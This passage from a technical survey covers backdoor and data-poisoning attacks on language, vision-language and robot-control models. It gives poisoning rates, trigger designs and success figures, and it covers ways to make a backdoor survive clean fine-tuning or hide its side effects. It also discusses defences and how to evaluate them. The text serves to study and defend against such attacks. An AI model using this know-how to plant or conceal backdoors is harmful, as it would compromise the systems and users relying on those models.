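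They also tried 485 different example pairs to see whether a better-chosen instruction would protect the model. The best pair reduced the loss of quality only from 67.27% to 65.90%, so changing the instruction does little to defend against a trigger in the input.

### Words that users type anyway

An attacker who can't edit the text can choose a word that users are likely to type, as Braun and colleagues did. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on image search in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*. The user submits a picture and describes how the wanted picture should differ from it. When the description contained the word "flower", the backdoored model was supposed to return a picture of Hello Kitty. The attacker can alter the training data and has access to the fine-tuning, but does nothing after deployment. The attacker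 could be a shop that trains its own product search, for example.

The trigger word appeared in 116 of 28,225 training examples. When the researchers changed the answer in all 116 to a picture of Hello Kitty, that picture came up in the top five results for 99.54% of searches containing the word. When they changed only 70, the figure fell to 73.52%. When they kept all 116 correct and added 70 altered copies of other examples, it was 56.62%. A model without the backdoor never returned the picture in the top five.

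An attacker who wants users to trigger the backdoor unknowingly needs a word common enough for them to type, such as "flower". But a common word is also likely to appear in the clean data that users fine-tune on, and every correct example containing it teaches the model the word's ordinary meaning. In one test, five more passes over clean data cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 10%.

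Zhang and colleagues made the backdoor more persistent by altering the pictures during poisoning. The altered pictures were of little help in predicting the target, so the model relied more on the word. After the same clean fine-tuning, the success rate stayed above 60%. The experiments covered image search and questions about medical pictures, with a separate backdoor for each, so they don't show that one word works across tasks.

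### Instructions to robots

Some of the most recent tests of instruction triggers are on models that control robots. Text triggers also work well in ordinary vision-language models. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports success rates of 73 to 100% for inserted words in one model, depending on the target.

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained three robot models to carry out a task chosen by the attacker when the instruction contained a trigger word. This is harder than making the robot fail, and random confusion is unlikely to produce the right sequence of movements. In simulation, the text trigger worked in 66.68% of trials on average, compared with 46.21% for an object placed in the scene. The text trigger's average ranged from 55.00% to 86.35% across the models. On a real robot arm, with both triggers present, the attack succeeded in half the trials.

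In one of their defences, Li and colleagues put a protective sentence before the instruction, telling the robot to do only normal tasks. The attack never succeeded, but the robot no longer completed any normal task either. This shows how sensitive such models are to wording, so a study that counts every failure as a successful attack also needs to try its trigger phrase on a clean model.

In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put four backdoors in one model, each triggered by an ordinary-sounding opening phrase such as "Based on the task description". Each phrase caused a different mistake, such as closing the gripper too early or letting go in the wrong place. An attack counted as successful only if the mistake happened close to the position the attacker had chosen.

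Ordinary poisoning often failed on OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two models. For example, it made the gripper open too early in at most 1.7% of simulated trials. The phrase was present throughout each demonstration, but the movements differed from normal ones only briefly, so the model mostly learned to ignore it. Liu and colleagues added a training objective that compares the movements with and without the phrase, which raised the rate to at least 95.6%. On the other model, π0.5, ordinary poisoning already caused the four mistakes in 80 to 100% of trials. With the new objective, π0.5 made the intended mistake in 93 to 100% of trials on a real robot.

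*FlowHijack* (2026) argues against text triggers for robots. It reports that they worked less well in preliminary tests because the models rely mostly on vision, and that an attacker can't easily add words to a user's prompt unnoticed. The results on π0.5 count against the first objection, since π0.5 is the same broad type of model as those *FlowHijack* attacks. The second objection is stronger, since a higher success rate in the laboratory doesn't show that an attacker could easily insert the trigger unnoticed.

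### Who writes the instruction

In a chat application, the user writes most of the text. An attacker who is the user can type any trigger, but mostly affects their own conversation, and could often get the same output by asking an ordinary model. The backdoor is more useful when the model would otherwise refuse the request, or when its output goes to other people or controls something. To reach other users, the attacker has to rely on those users typing the trigger by chance.

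The model can also supply the trigger word itself. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) uses innocent-looking questions to get a chatbot to say the word in its answer, which makes it part of the conversation for the next turn. The trigger has to be rare in normal conversations but easy to bring up with the right question, so the method suits an attacker who can steer the conversation.

In many applications, such as the photo-sorting app mentioned earlier, the developer writes one fixed instruction that customers can't edit. If this instruction contained the trigger, the backdoor would always be active, and the developer would probably notice in the first test. A fixed instruction is therefore useful to the attacker only if the backdoor also depends on something else that varies.

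*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) uses a robot's starting position as the physical trigger and a marker at the end of the instruction to determine whether that trigger has any effect. In principle, a fixed instruction could contain the marker that enables the backdoor, while the attacker controls the position. But the attacker would then need access to the robot's surroundings, so the instruction would no longer solve the problem of getting the trigger to the model.

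Some instructions are fixed except for fields that vary by user. In the agents described in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, includes the user's location and IP address. A backdoor can respond to a particular city or network, so the application inserts the trigger automatically for users there. The attacker can therefore choose victims without touching the prompt, but only in applications that pass such details to the model.

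If the customer supplies text, the attacker can put an instruction-like phrase there, and the model may respond to it even though it is in the wrong place. Raghuram and colleagues found that a backdoor trained with the phrase at the end of reviews still worked 67.87% of the time when they moved the phrase to the start, and 35.20% of the time when they put it at a random point. They describe a defence called StruQ, which puts special markers between instruction and content and trains the model to ignore instructions in the content. StruQ relies on the instruction itself being trustworthy, which is reasonable for a fixed instruction but not for training data in which paid workers wrote the instructions.

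Fine-tuning also makes the attack harder, because OFA's users can write their own instructions. If a user's wording happens to include the trigger, every clean training example pairs the trigger with a correct answer. The experiments with "flower" suggest that this would weaken the backdoor quickly. If the wording doesn't include the trigger, the backdoor may survive, but someone has to add the trigger later to activate it.

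A close paraphrase could leave the trigger partly intact. Raghuram and colleagues replaced "honest" with "candid" in one trigger phrase, and the attack still succeeded on 95.61% of SST-2 reviews and about 67% of Yelp and Amazon reviews. When they kept only one word of "tell me seriously", success on SST-2 fell to 20.94%. A user who rewrites the instruction from scratch would therefore probably remove the trigger without knowing it was there.

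## Why text triggers tend to dominate image triggers

An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim's system will take text, images or both might train one backdoor with a text trigger and an image trigger, expecting either to activate it. In most published tests, only one of the two triggers works on its own, usually the text one. A success rate measured with both triggers present doesn't show whether each works alone.

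### Text and image triggers on their own

*BackdoorVLM* compares 12 attacks: three with text triggers, five with image triggers and four with both. It tests them on two 7-billion-parameter vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, using three datasets of captions, questions and conversations about pictures. The researchers mixed about 200 poisoned examples into 20,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%, and trained the language model and the connector but not the image encoder.

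There were five target behaviours: refusing to answer, adding a fixed sentence to a normal answer, complying with harmful requests, calling a car a banana, and describing the Mona Lisa whatever the picture showed. Text triggers worked 97.6 to 100% of the time for every target except the banana, where they ranged from 18.2 to 77.5%. Image triggers varied much more:

| Image trigger | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
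|---|---|---|
| Small patch of noise | 0–32.3% | 0–37.2% |
| Wave pattern over the whole picture | 0–31.0% | 0–34.6% |
| Cartoon blended faintly over the whole picture | 70.2–97.3% | 29.9–72.2% |
| A different picture replacing the original | 98.9–99.9% | 79.1–100% |

The upper ends of the patch's ranges overstate its effect. Both are for harmful requests, and the models complied with 26.1% (LLaVA) and 15.4% (Qwen) of these without the trigger, so the patch added only about 6 and 22 percentage points, respectively. For refusals and the added sentence, which never appeared without a trigger, the patch worked at most 5.2% of the time.

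The researchers suggest that models learn large changes to a picture more easily than small ones. The patch was 30 pixels wide and its position varied. The cartoon covered the whole picture, so even part of it might be enough to activate the backdoor. But the wave pattern did too, and it performed about as badly as the patch, so size can't be the only factor.

Small image triggers can work if the attacker poisons more examples. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the patch worked on LLaVA at least 98% of the time for three targets, but 71.7% for the banana and 65.4% for the Mona Lisa. In a separate comparison at the same rate, training the image encoder as well raised the patch's success on the Mona Lisa from 59.5% to 98.4%.

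### Both triggers trained together

In the four joint attacks, every poisoned example contained both a text trigger and an image trigger. The researchers then tested each trigger alone. One attack trained LLaVA to refuse when it saw a particular word and image patch. It worked 100% of the time with both triggers or with the word alone, and never with the patch alone. Across all four attacks, both models and all five targets, the image trigger alone worked at most 11.2% of the time.

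This doesn't show that the word stopped the model from learning the patch, because at a 1% poisoning rate the patch failed even when it was the only trigger. Longer training gives a better comparison. After five passes through the data, a patch trained by itself worked for some targets, such as refusals, but a patch trained with a word still had a near-zero success rate when shown alone.

*Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test as part of its work on removing backdoors. The poisoning rate was 15%, at which the patch works well by itself. The table compares a patch trained alone with one trained together with a word.

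| Model and target | Patch trained alone | Joint attack, both triggers | Joint attack, patch only | Joint attack, word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, added sentence | 90.8% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, added sentence | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, added sentence | 97.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, refusal | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, refusal | 82.4% | 100.0% | 10.4% | 74.4% |
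| Qwen2.5-VL, refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 16.8% |

In four of the six cases, a patch that worked more than 90% of the time by itself stopped working completely when the researchers trained it together with a word, so the two triggers seem to compete.

Text triggers usually dominate, but the result can vary even for a single model. In the last row, Qwen2.5-VL learned to refuse mainly because of the patch, although the word worked every time when trained alone. When the target was an added sentence, the same model relied entirely on the word. *BackdoorVLM* tested this model with the same kind of triggers and refusal as the target, and found the opposite result, with 99.8% success for the word alone and zero for the patch alone. The two studies used different poisoning rates and training methods, and Wei, Fan and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so chance may also have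 played a part.

### Making the backdoor need both triggers

An attacker can make the model use the weaker trigger by adding training examples that contain only one of the two triggers and have normal answers. *BackdoorVLM* tested this with a word and a patch. Qwen2.5-VL then refused 9.8% of the time for the word alone, never for the patch alone, and 93.6% of the time for both. The model could evidently detect the patch and used it once the word was no longer enough to predict a refusal.

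On LLaVA, the same change mostly weakened the attack. Success on harmful requests fell from 99.9% to 24.0% with both triggers, and was still 19.7% with only the word. But a patch that the researchers had optimised beforehand, combined with its own text trigger, made LLaVA refuse 98.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the text alone.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* uses a similar method for robots. Its training data pair incomplete versions of the trigger with normal movements, so that the backdoor doesn't activate in response to the starting position, the picture or the instruction alone. Because this backdoor needs every modality at once, it is the opposite of modality-agnostic and can't work in a system that accepts only one of them.

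### Measuring each modality's contribution

In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem "backdoor modality collapse", where every modality contains a trigger but only some of the triggers have a real effect. They studied it in InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They fine-tuned the model on captioned photographs of faces to return the photograph unchanged on clean inputs and a picture of a cat on triggered inputs. The image trigger was an object added to the photograph, and the text trigger was a word or short phrase in the caption.

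They first define a score *v* for each combination of triggers. They use CLIP, a model that turns pictures into vectors, to measure how similar the output is to the attacker's target and to the correct output. The score is the first similarity minus the second. Let *v*(∅) be the score without triggers, *v*(I) with the image trigger, *v*(T) with the text trigger and *v*(IT) with both. The contribution of the image trigger, which they call Trigger Modality Attribution, is

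$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(IT)-v(T)\big].$$

This is the average increase from adding the image trigger, once to a clean caption and once to a caption that already has the text trigger. Swapping the two modalities gives the text contribution, φ<sub>T</sub>. The method is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint result among the players who produced it. A second measure, Cross-Trigger Interaction, compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

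$$\mathcal{I} = v(IT)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing).$$

In one setting, the image trigger was a white box and the text trigger was a made-up word. Three kinds of poisoned examples (box only, word only, and both) each made up 5% of the training data. The published values are φ<sub>T</sub> = 0.9743, φ<sub>I</sub> = 0.0060 and 𝓘 = −0.0089. These imply that adding the box alone to a clean input raised the score by about 0.0105, adding the word alone raised it by 0.9788, and adding both raised it by 0.9803.

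Adding the box raises the score by 0.0105 when the caption is clean and by 0.9803 − 0.9788 = 0.0015 when the caption contains the word, so the box's average contribution is 0.0060. Adding the word raises the score by 0.9788 without the box and by 0.9803 − 0.0105 = 0.9698 with it, so the word's average contribution is 0.9743. The word accounts for 99.4% of the joint effect (0.9743/0.9803). The score measures similarity, so 0.974 doesn't mean that the attack worked 97.4% of the time.

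The text trigger contributed far more than the image trigger in all 18 settings, which combined three pairs of triggers, three poisoning rates and two ways of mixing the poisoned examples. The text contribution ranged from 0.738 to 1.004, and the image contribution from 0.004 to 0.140. The highest image values came from glasses added to the face. In one of those settings, the glasses alone raised the score by about 0.229, compared with 0.846 for the trigger word. Some of that 0.229 might be unrelated to the backdoor, because a returned photograph with glasses is less similar to a correct output without them. Running the same test on a clean model would show how much of the increase is unrelated.

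Wang, Dai and colleagues interpret negative interaction values as a sign that the triggers are redundant or interfere with each other. But a modality-agnostic attack needs redundant triggers. The table shows three idealised backdoors, scored from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success).

| What activates the backdoor | Image alone | Text alone | Both | φ<sub>I</sub> | φ<sub>T</sub> | 𝓘 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
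| Either trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Only the text trigger | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both triggers together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |

An ideal modality-agnostic backdoor has the most negative interaction of the three. Its triggers make the same contributions as those of a backdoor that needs both triggers, so equal contributions don't show that each trigger works alone. In the refusal attack on Qwen2.5-VL with the extra training examples, the patch alone never worked and the word alone rarely did, yet their contributions are similar. Using the attack's success rates as scores, and assuming no refusals without a trigger, the patch contributes 41.9 points and the word 51.7.

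### Does training settle on the easier trigger?

Wang, Dai and colleagues suggest that the text trigger produces stronger and more consistent gradients, the signals that determine how training changes the weights. Training would then reduce the error fastest by learning the text trigger, and would neglect the image trigger. They also suggest that the model discards fine detail in images because that detail is harder to align with text. They present both explanations as hypotheses and did not measure the gradients.

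The first explanation makes sense when every poisoned example contains both triggers. Once the model has learned the word, it already gives the attacker's output on all of these examples, so little error remains to make it learn the patch. This fits the results of Wei, Fan and colleagues, where a patch that worked alone failed after training with a word. Wang, Dai and colleagues also found that their image triggers could work alone. Models trained with only an image trigger produced the target 60.9 to 77.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for models trained with only a text trigger.

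This explanation doesn't fully account for the white box, though. In that experiment, a third of the poisoned examples had the box but not the word. A model that relied only on the word would get all of these wrong, and the remaining error should have pushed it to learn the box as well. Yet the box alone had almost no effect. Perhaps the training was too short, or learning the word interfered with learning the box.

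The task may also have favoured text. On clean examples, the model had to return the photograph unchanged, so it could ignore the caption. Learning to respond to a trigger word therefore didn't interfere with copying the photograph, whereas learning the image trigger required an exception to it. An editing task in which the model has to use the caption would be a fairer test.

Vision-language models may also favour text for reasons unrelated to backdoors. *When Language Overrules* (2025) links text dominance to the many redundant tokens in pictures, sound and video, which leave little attention for each token. In LLaVA-1.5, a picture takes up 576 tokens, while an instruction usually takes up a few dozen. A trigger word therefore makes up a larger share of the text than a small patch does of the picture, which might help explain why some triggers that cover the whole picture work better than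 small patches.

In the same study, removing up to 90% of the image tokens could reduce text dominance without lowering accuracy. Representing graphs with compact tokens could even reverse it. The study warns that its attention measures don't establish cause, and it did not test backdoors. Repeating the joint attacks with fewer image tokens would be a fairly direct test of whether the number of image tokens helps explain why text triggers dominate.

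### When the image trigger wins

Robot models are the clearest exception. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot model to open its gripper when a trigger appeared, poisoning only one or two of the 432 demonstrations (0.31%). Over three training runs, a red circle in the camera image worked 98.67% of the time on average. A word in the instruction averaged 31.17%, with a standard deviation of 53 points, which would happen if one run reached about 92% and the other two were near zero. When 5% of the demonstrations were poisoned, the word worked every time.

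A model trained with both triggers relied on the circle. Removing the word left the attack's success rate at 100%, while removing the circle reduced it to 1%. When each trigger was trained alone, the circle also transferred better to a different set of simulated tasks, where it worked 96.27% of the time, compared with 0.72% for the word.

The timing of the triggers may explain this. In the joint training, the word was in the instruction for the whole demonstration, including the part where the robot moved normally. The circle appeared only once the gripper was supposed to open, so it predicted the target behaviour better.

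In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the trigger word and the trigger object in the scene were each present throughout, and the target was a sequence of movements. The word alone did better than the object alone, and it also did better than the two together (66.68% success compared with 58.40%). They attribute this to interaction between the modalities during training, but did not test the two parts of the joint trigger separately.

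These results suggest more generally that training favours whichever trigger predicts the target most easily. This is often the text trigger, because a word produces the same tokens every time, while an image trigger changes with its position and background. Robot models might also depend more on vision. In preliminary tests for *FlowHijack*, a robot model relied on the objects in view when the instruction was incomplete.

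There is fairly good evidence that triggers compete, but it doesn't show why text usually dominates. Researchers could investigate this by measuring the gradients from each trigger during training, or by training the model on the image trigger first and adding the text trigger later. If the image trigger still worked after that, the order of learning would matter more than any fixed bias toward text.

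### Testing each trigger alone

A joint success rate can't show that an attack is modality-agnostic. Researchers need to test inputs with no trigger, the image trigger alone, the text trigger alone, and both triggers, and run the same inputs through a clean model. They should then calculate the backdoor's effect, Δ<sub>*T*</sub>, separately for each single trigger. The smaller value is the one that matters to an attacker who can't choose the modality.

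By this standard, the joint attacks do badly. The best result in the two vision-language studies is from Wei, Fan and colleagues' refusal attack on Qwen2.5-VL, whose weaker trigger worked only 16.8% of the time, even though the joint success rate was 100%. Most of the other attacks would be useless to an attacker who can upload a photograph but can't change the text.

These separate tests still leave out pure text tasks, which have no picture. Their "text only" condition pairs a triggered prompt with a clean picture. Adding a picture can change the result considerably. For example, the text trigger on Gemma 3 usually failed when a photograph was present.

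The two vision-language studies also trained their joint attacks only on examples with both triggers, so the models saw no examples in which one trigger was enough. An attacker who wanted a modality-agnostic backdoor would include examples with each trigger alone. This might well work on LLaVA, where the patch alone worked at a 5% poisoning rate. Wang, Dai and colleagues trained on such a mixture, but only in a diffusion model, and the image trigger still had almost no effect for two of the three pairs.

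ToBAC, the attack that links a word to a picture and the picture to a message, avoided competition between text and image triggers by never training the model on the word and the message together. The picture was therefore the only trigger the model could learn for the message, and new pictures of the target usually made the model write the message without the word.

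## Choosing a target when the downstream task is unknown

An attacker who doesn't know the user's task has no obvious output to train the model towards, because they don't know whether the output will be a label, a sentence or a picture, or which mistakes would do harm. For example, a spammer gains from a broken spam filter if it lets everything through, but not if it blocks everything.

### Making every answer worse

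Chen, Meng and colleagues did much the same to BERT with BadPre before Yun and colleagues made speech models go wrong on every task. BERT learns language by predicting missing words in ordinary text. The attackers inserted a rare string, the trigger, into some training sentences and replaced the correct answers with random words, so that the model would badly represent any sentence containing the trigger. They then fine-tuned the poisoned model on ten tasks. The table shows scores on triggered inputs for seven of them. For tasks that use two texts, the trigger is in the first.

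| Task | Score | Clean model | BadPre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels (SST-2) | accuracy | 92.20 | 51.26 |
| Does a text answer a question? (QNLI) | accuracy | 90.06 | 50.54 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? Three labels (MNLI) | accuracy | 83.92 | 33.02 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | accuracy / F1 | 81.37 / 87.29 | 31.62 / 0 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | correlation | 32.30 | 0 |
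| Finding names in a text | F1 | 87.95 | 40.94 |
| Answering questions about a text | F1 | 74.95 | 60.94 |

The paraphrase result suggests that the model answered "not a paraphrase" every time and was right only about the 31.62% of pairs that weren't. Its F1 score of zero means that it never correctly recognised a paraphrase, whereas a model that guessed would have recognised some. Accuracy of about a half with two labels and a third with three is also consistent with giving the same answer every time, but it could come from guessing too.

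Even if the model gives every triggered input the same label, it still gets half the answers right on a balanced two-label task. The label also has to be one that helps the attacker. A spammer gains nothing from a trigger that makes the filter always answer "spam".

On CoLA, the trigger itself causes some of the drop in score. The stray string makes a sentence less grammatical, and it lowered the clean model's score from 54.17 to 32.30.

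Chen, Meng and colleagues also tried replacing the missing word with its antonym, but this failed completely, with accuracy on triggered film reviews at 92.32%. They suspect it failed because a word and its antonym fit the same contexts, so predicting one instead of the other hardly changes how the model represents the sentence.

### Tying the trigger to a fixed vector

The user of a model such as BERT adds an output layer that the attacker can't train, but the attacker can control the vector that goes into it. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to produce one predefined vector, such as a row of ones, whenever the text contains the trigger. They call this vector a predefined output representation (POR). The output layer then receives the same input for every text with the trigger, so it returns the same label.

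Planting this backdoor requires no labels at all. The attacker makes two copies of the model and freezes one as a reference. On clean text, training keeps all the vectors of the other copy close to those of the reference. On triggered text, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}} = \mathrm{MSE}(h_0, v) + \sum_{i \ge 1} \mathrm{MSE}(h_i, h_i'),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference, *h*<sub>0</sub> is the vector that classifiers use, *v* is the attacker's choice, and *h<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>i</sub>*′ are the vectors of the other tokens in the trained copy and the reference. For tasks that label every word, such as finding names, the attacker can predefine the vectors of all the tokens. Shen, Ji and colleagues uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face, a public model repository, which confirmed the threat.

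In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to text and images with their neuron-level backdoor attack (NeuBA). They poisoned two language models and two image models, each with six triggers, and fine-tuned them on three text tasks and three image tasks, all with two labels. They report success rates of 91.9 to 100% for text and 100% for images. The same method therefore works in both modalities, but each model had a backdoor in only one.

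*BadEncoder* (2021) describes a way to backdoor an image encoder so that several classifiers for different tasks inherit the backdoor at once. The experiments included CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

### Why the attacker can't choose the label

The user's output layer starts from random weights, and its training says little about vectors that never occur in clean data. An invented example with two numbers per vector shows the consequence. Suppose that positive film reviews produce the vector (1, 0) and negative ones (−1, 0). The output layer computes

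$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + b$$

and answers "positive" if *s* is above zero. The second number is zero for every clean review, so *w*<sub>2</sub> has no effect on the training error and stays at its random starting value.

Suppose two users train classifiers on the same reviews. Both end up with *w*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *b* = 0, but one has *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and the other *w*<sub>2</sub> = −1. The classifiers agree on every clean review. The attacker's trigger produces the vector (1, 3), which scores 2 + 3 = 5 for the first user and 2 − 3 = −1 for the second, so the first classifier answers "positive" and the second "negative". Before releasing the model, the attacker had no way to predict which user would get which answer.

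A second trigger with the opposite vector, (−1, −3), scores −5 and 1. For each user, one trigger now produces "positive" and the other produces "negative". This can fail if the constant *b* is large. If the second user had *b* = 1.5, clean reviews would still get the right labels, but the two triggers would score 0.5 and 2.5, so both would produce "positive".

With three labels, two opposite vectors aren't enough, even without the constants. If one vector gives the labels scores of 2, 1 and −3, it selects the first label. Its opposite gives −2, −1 and 3 and selects the third, so neither selects the second. Shen, Ji and colleagues therefore use many triggers with different vectors. *Patronus* (2025), a later paper on defences, describes their two schemes. Both divide the vector into blocks and fill each block with either 1 or −1. One scheme switches the blocks from −1 to 1 one after another,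 so three blocks give four vectors. The other uses every combination, which gives eight.

NeuBA's results confirm that the label is unpredictable, since the labels that the triggers produced changed when Zhang, Xiao and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds. The published success rate for each label is the best across these seeds, so rates near 100% for both labels don't show that an attacker could get both from a single user's model. All six triggers might produce the same label, and a task with more labels than triggers is even harder to attack.

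An attacker who can query the finished system can test each trigger and keep the one that produces the desired label. This works for a spammer with access to the filter, but not for an attacker who relies on other people typing the trigger by chance, because that attacker can't match triggers to labels before releasing the model.

### What a backdoor does in unrelated tasks

Even a backdoor with a carefully chosen label can end up in a task where that label doesn't exist. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *The Ripple Effect*. They poisoned four language models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5) on one task, such as classifying film reviews, by replacing the first word of 1% of the training texts with a trigger word and changing those texts' labels. They then removed the output layer, froze the rest of the model and trained a new output layer for another task. Their experiments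 used 16 text datasets in total.

On the new tasks, triggered inputs tended to fall into a single class. The table shows the results for BERT with the trigger word "Trump" on DBPedia, where the task is to sort descriptions into 14 categories.

| Attacker's original target | DBPedia category most triggered inputs received | Share of clean inputs | Share of triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative review | Animal | 6.09% | 99.88% |
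| Positive review | Album | 19.24% | 80.84% |
| Business news | Company | 10.82% | 100.00% |
| Sports news | Athlete | 7.98% | 99.99% |
| World news | Office holder | 9.54% | 99.94% |
| Science and technology news | Animal | 17.01% | 98.87% |

Zhang, Shen and colleagues rule out similarity between the labels as the root cause, because they see no connection for world news or for science and technology. That conclusion seems too strong. Business news mapped to companies, sports news mapped to athletes, and world news often features office holders. Perhaps the backdoor moves triggered text to the region where BERT represents business news, and the new output layer then picks its closest category. If so, an attacker who can guess the subject of the user's task may have some influence over the label.

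To measure the effect, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_k P(k)\,\ln\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)},$$

where *P*(*k*) is the share of triggered inputs that get label *k* and *Q*(*k*) is the share of clean inputs that do. It is zero if the shares are equal. If all triggered inputs get one label, and that label has a share *q* of the clean inputs, the divergence is ln(1/*q*). For "Animal" in the first row, this gives 2.80, close to the published 2.79. For two equally common labels, it gives only 0.69. Both values mean a complete collapse into one class, so the scores can't be compared between tasks.

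The collapse is common but not universal. BART with a "positive" target hardly changed its answers on several tasks. In sorting documents by type of cancer, for example, the divergence was 0.003, compared with 1.32 when the target was "negative". The collapse also appeared in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, which put 98.8% of triggered tweets in one of two classes that were equally common for clean tweets. In images, a backdoor planted with CIFAR-10 carried over to recognising house numbers, where the share of images classified as nines rose from 4.21% to 42.88%.

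These experiments favour the backdoor because the user trains only the output layer, leaving the poisoned weights unchanged. They also compare triggered and clean inputs only on the poisoned model and don't test the triggered inputs on a clean one. Some of the smaller shifts may therefore come from the trigger word itself rather than the backdoor, though a name alone is unlikely to make a model label nearly every description as an animal.

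These side effects are a risk for an attacker interested in one task, since a user might notice them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues reduced them by also training on four other tasks, with the trigger word inserted and the labels left correct. When T5 sorted products from an online shop, its divergence fell from 1.83 to 0.0009, and in most other cases divergence fell below 0.1. The backdoor still worked almost every time on the original film reviews. A tester therefore can't rely on strange results in other tasks to reveal a backdoor.

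The same training may also have made the backdoor narrower than the attacker wanted. On a second set of film reviews, with a newly trained output layer, success rates ranged from 61.5% to 96.1%. These rates seem to include reviews that were already in the target class, which made up half of the test set. If so, excluding them with the earlier formula lowers the weakest backdoor's success rate to about 23%.

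### What changes in a unified model

OFA's users keep the output layer the attacker released, which removes much of the uncertainty in the two-label example. Fine-tuning will change the layer's weights, but it starts from values the attacker knows and can train. The attacker can also target text instead of a vector by training the model to write a fixed message whatever the instruction asks for.

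The message would work in open-ended tasks such as captioning and summarising. In classification, Wang and colleagues restrict the output with a prefix tree, a branching list of the permitted answers. In their example, the labels are "blue sky", "blue ocean" and "green". The first word can only be "blue" or "green", and after "blue" the model can only choose "sky" or "ocean". The software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. If *z<sub>k</sub>* is the model's score for token *k* and *A* is the set of tokens permitted at that point, then

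$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}} \quad \text{for } k \in A, \qquad P(k) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

If a task restricts the model's answers to a set of labels, a target outside that set can't appear, however well the attacker has trained it. Suppose a trigger in a film review makes the model assign a probability of 99% to the attacker's message, 0.6% to "positive" and 0.4% to "negative". With the message excluded, the probabilities become 60% and 40%, and the model answers "positive". The attacker may never have trained the model to prefer one label over the other. If the model's preference still depends on what the review says, it answers correctly and the backdoor has no visible effect, even if the same backdoor works every time in captioning.

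OFA used the tree to sort pictures into 1,000 classes and to answer questions about pictures, where it allowed only the 3,129 most frequent answers. Wang and colleagues introduced the tree to make training more efficient and prevent invalid labels, so its value against backdoors is accidental. Removing it lowered scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five tasks they checked, so some users might leave it out. The tree also doesn't stop a wrong answer that is on the list.

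The tree also applies during fine-tuning, so the user's training compares the permitted labels only with one another and never directly lowers the score of the attacker's message. Changes to the shared weights could still break the link between the trigger and the message.

### Targets that fit many prompts

An attacker who expects a prefix tree can choose a target that is likely to be among the permitted answers. In OFA, "no" is a permitted answer in six of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Five contain only text, with tasks such as recognising duplicate questions, and the task in the sixth is to judge whether a picture and a text together imply another text. A backdoor that always produced "no" would therefore give a permitted answer in all six datasets, covering both text and pictures.

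A target of "no" would still not work for every task. It can't be the label of a film review or an ImageNet photograph, and it is no longer a possible label if a user fine-tunes with "true" and "false" instead. The effect of a false "no" also depends on the question. It makes a duplicate question look new, which is a nuisance, but in another application it might lead a system to approve something dangerous.

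In a chatbot that writes free text, a refusal fits almost any request, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the subject. Refusals were also among the most reliable targets in the experiments on vision-language models described earlier. But a refusal only denies service, and a user will probably notice it. Software that expects a label will treat it as an error.

*BadToken* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to leave most of the model's answer intact, in which the attacker doesn't know the user's task or instructions. In one version, the model replaces a chosen word with another, such as "red" with "green" when it describes a traffic light, and answers normally if the chosen word wouldn't have appeared. In the other, the model adds a fixed text to its normal answer. The trigger was a small logo in the corner of the picture.

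The backdoor was trained on requests to describe a picture in detail, then tested on both descriptions and short answers to questions. The poisoned training included no short-answer questions. The table shows some of the results for LLaVA, with 100 examples of each task.

| Change to the answer | Success in descriptions | Success in short answers |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" becomes "cat" | 98% | 90% |
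| "bird" becomes "airplane" | 96% | 73% |
| "car" becomes "ship" | 95% | 39% |
| "apple" becomes "elephant" | 98% | 37% |
| Misleading text at the start | 100% | 46% |
| Malicious link added | 100% | 31% |
| Refusal added at the end | 100% | 16% |

Across all ten targets, replacing a word worked 97.4% of the time in descriptions and 65.2% in short answers. Adding text worked 99.6% of the time in descriptions and 28.2% in short answers. Yuan, Shi and colleagues attribute the weaker results for added text to answer length, since a model that normally replies in a word or two is less likely to append a sentence. So a target that fits any prompt grammatically can still depend on the format the model learned it in.

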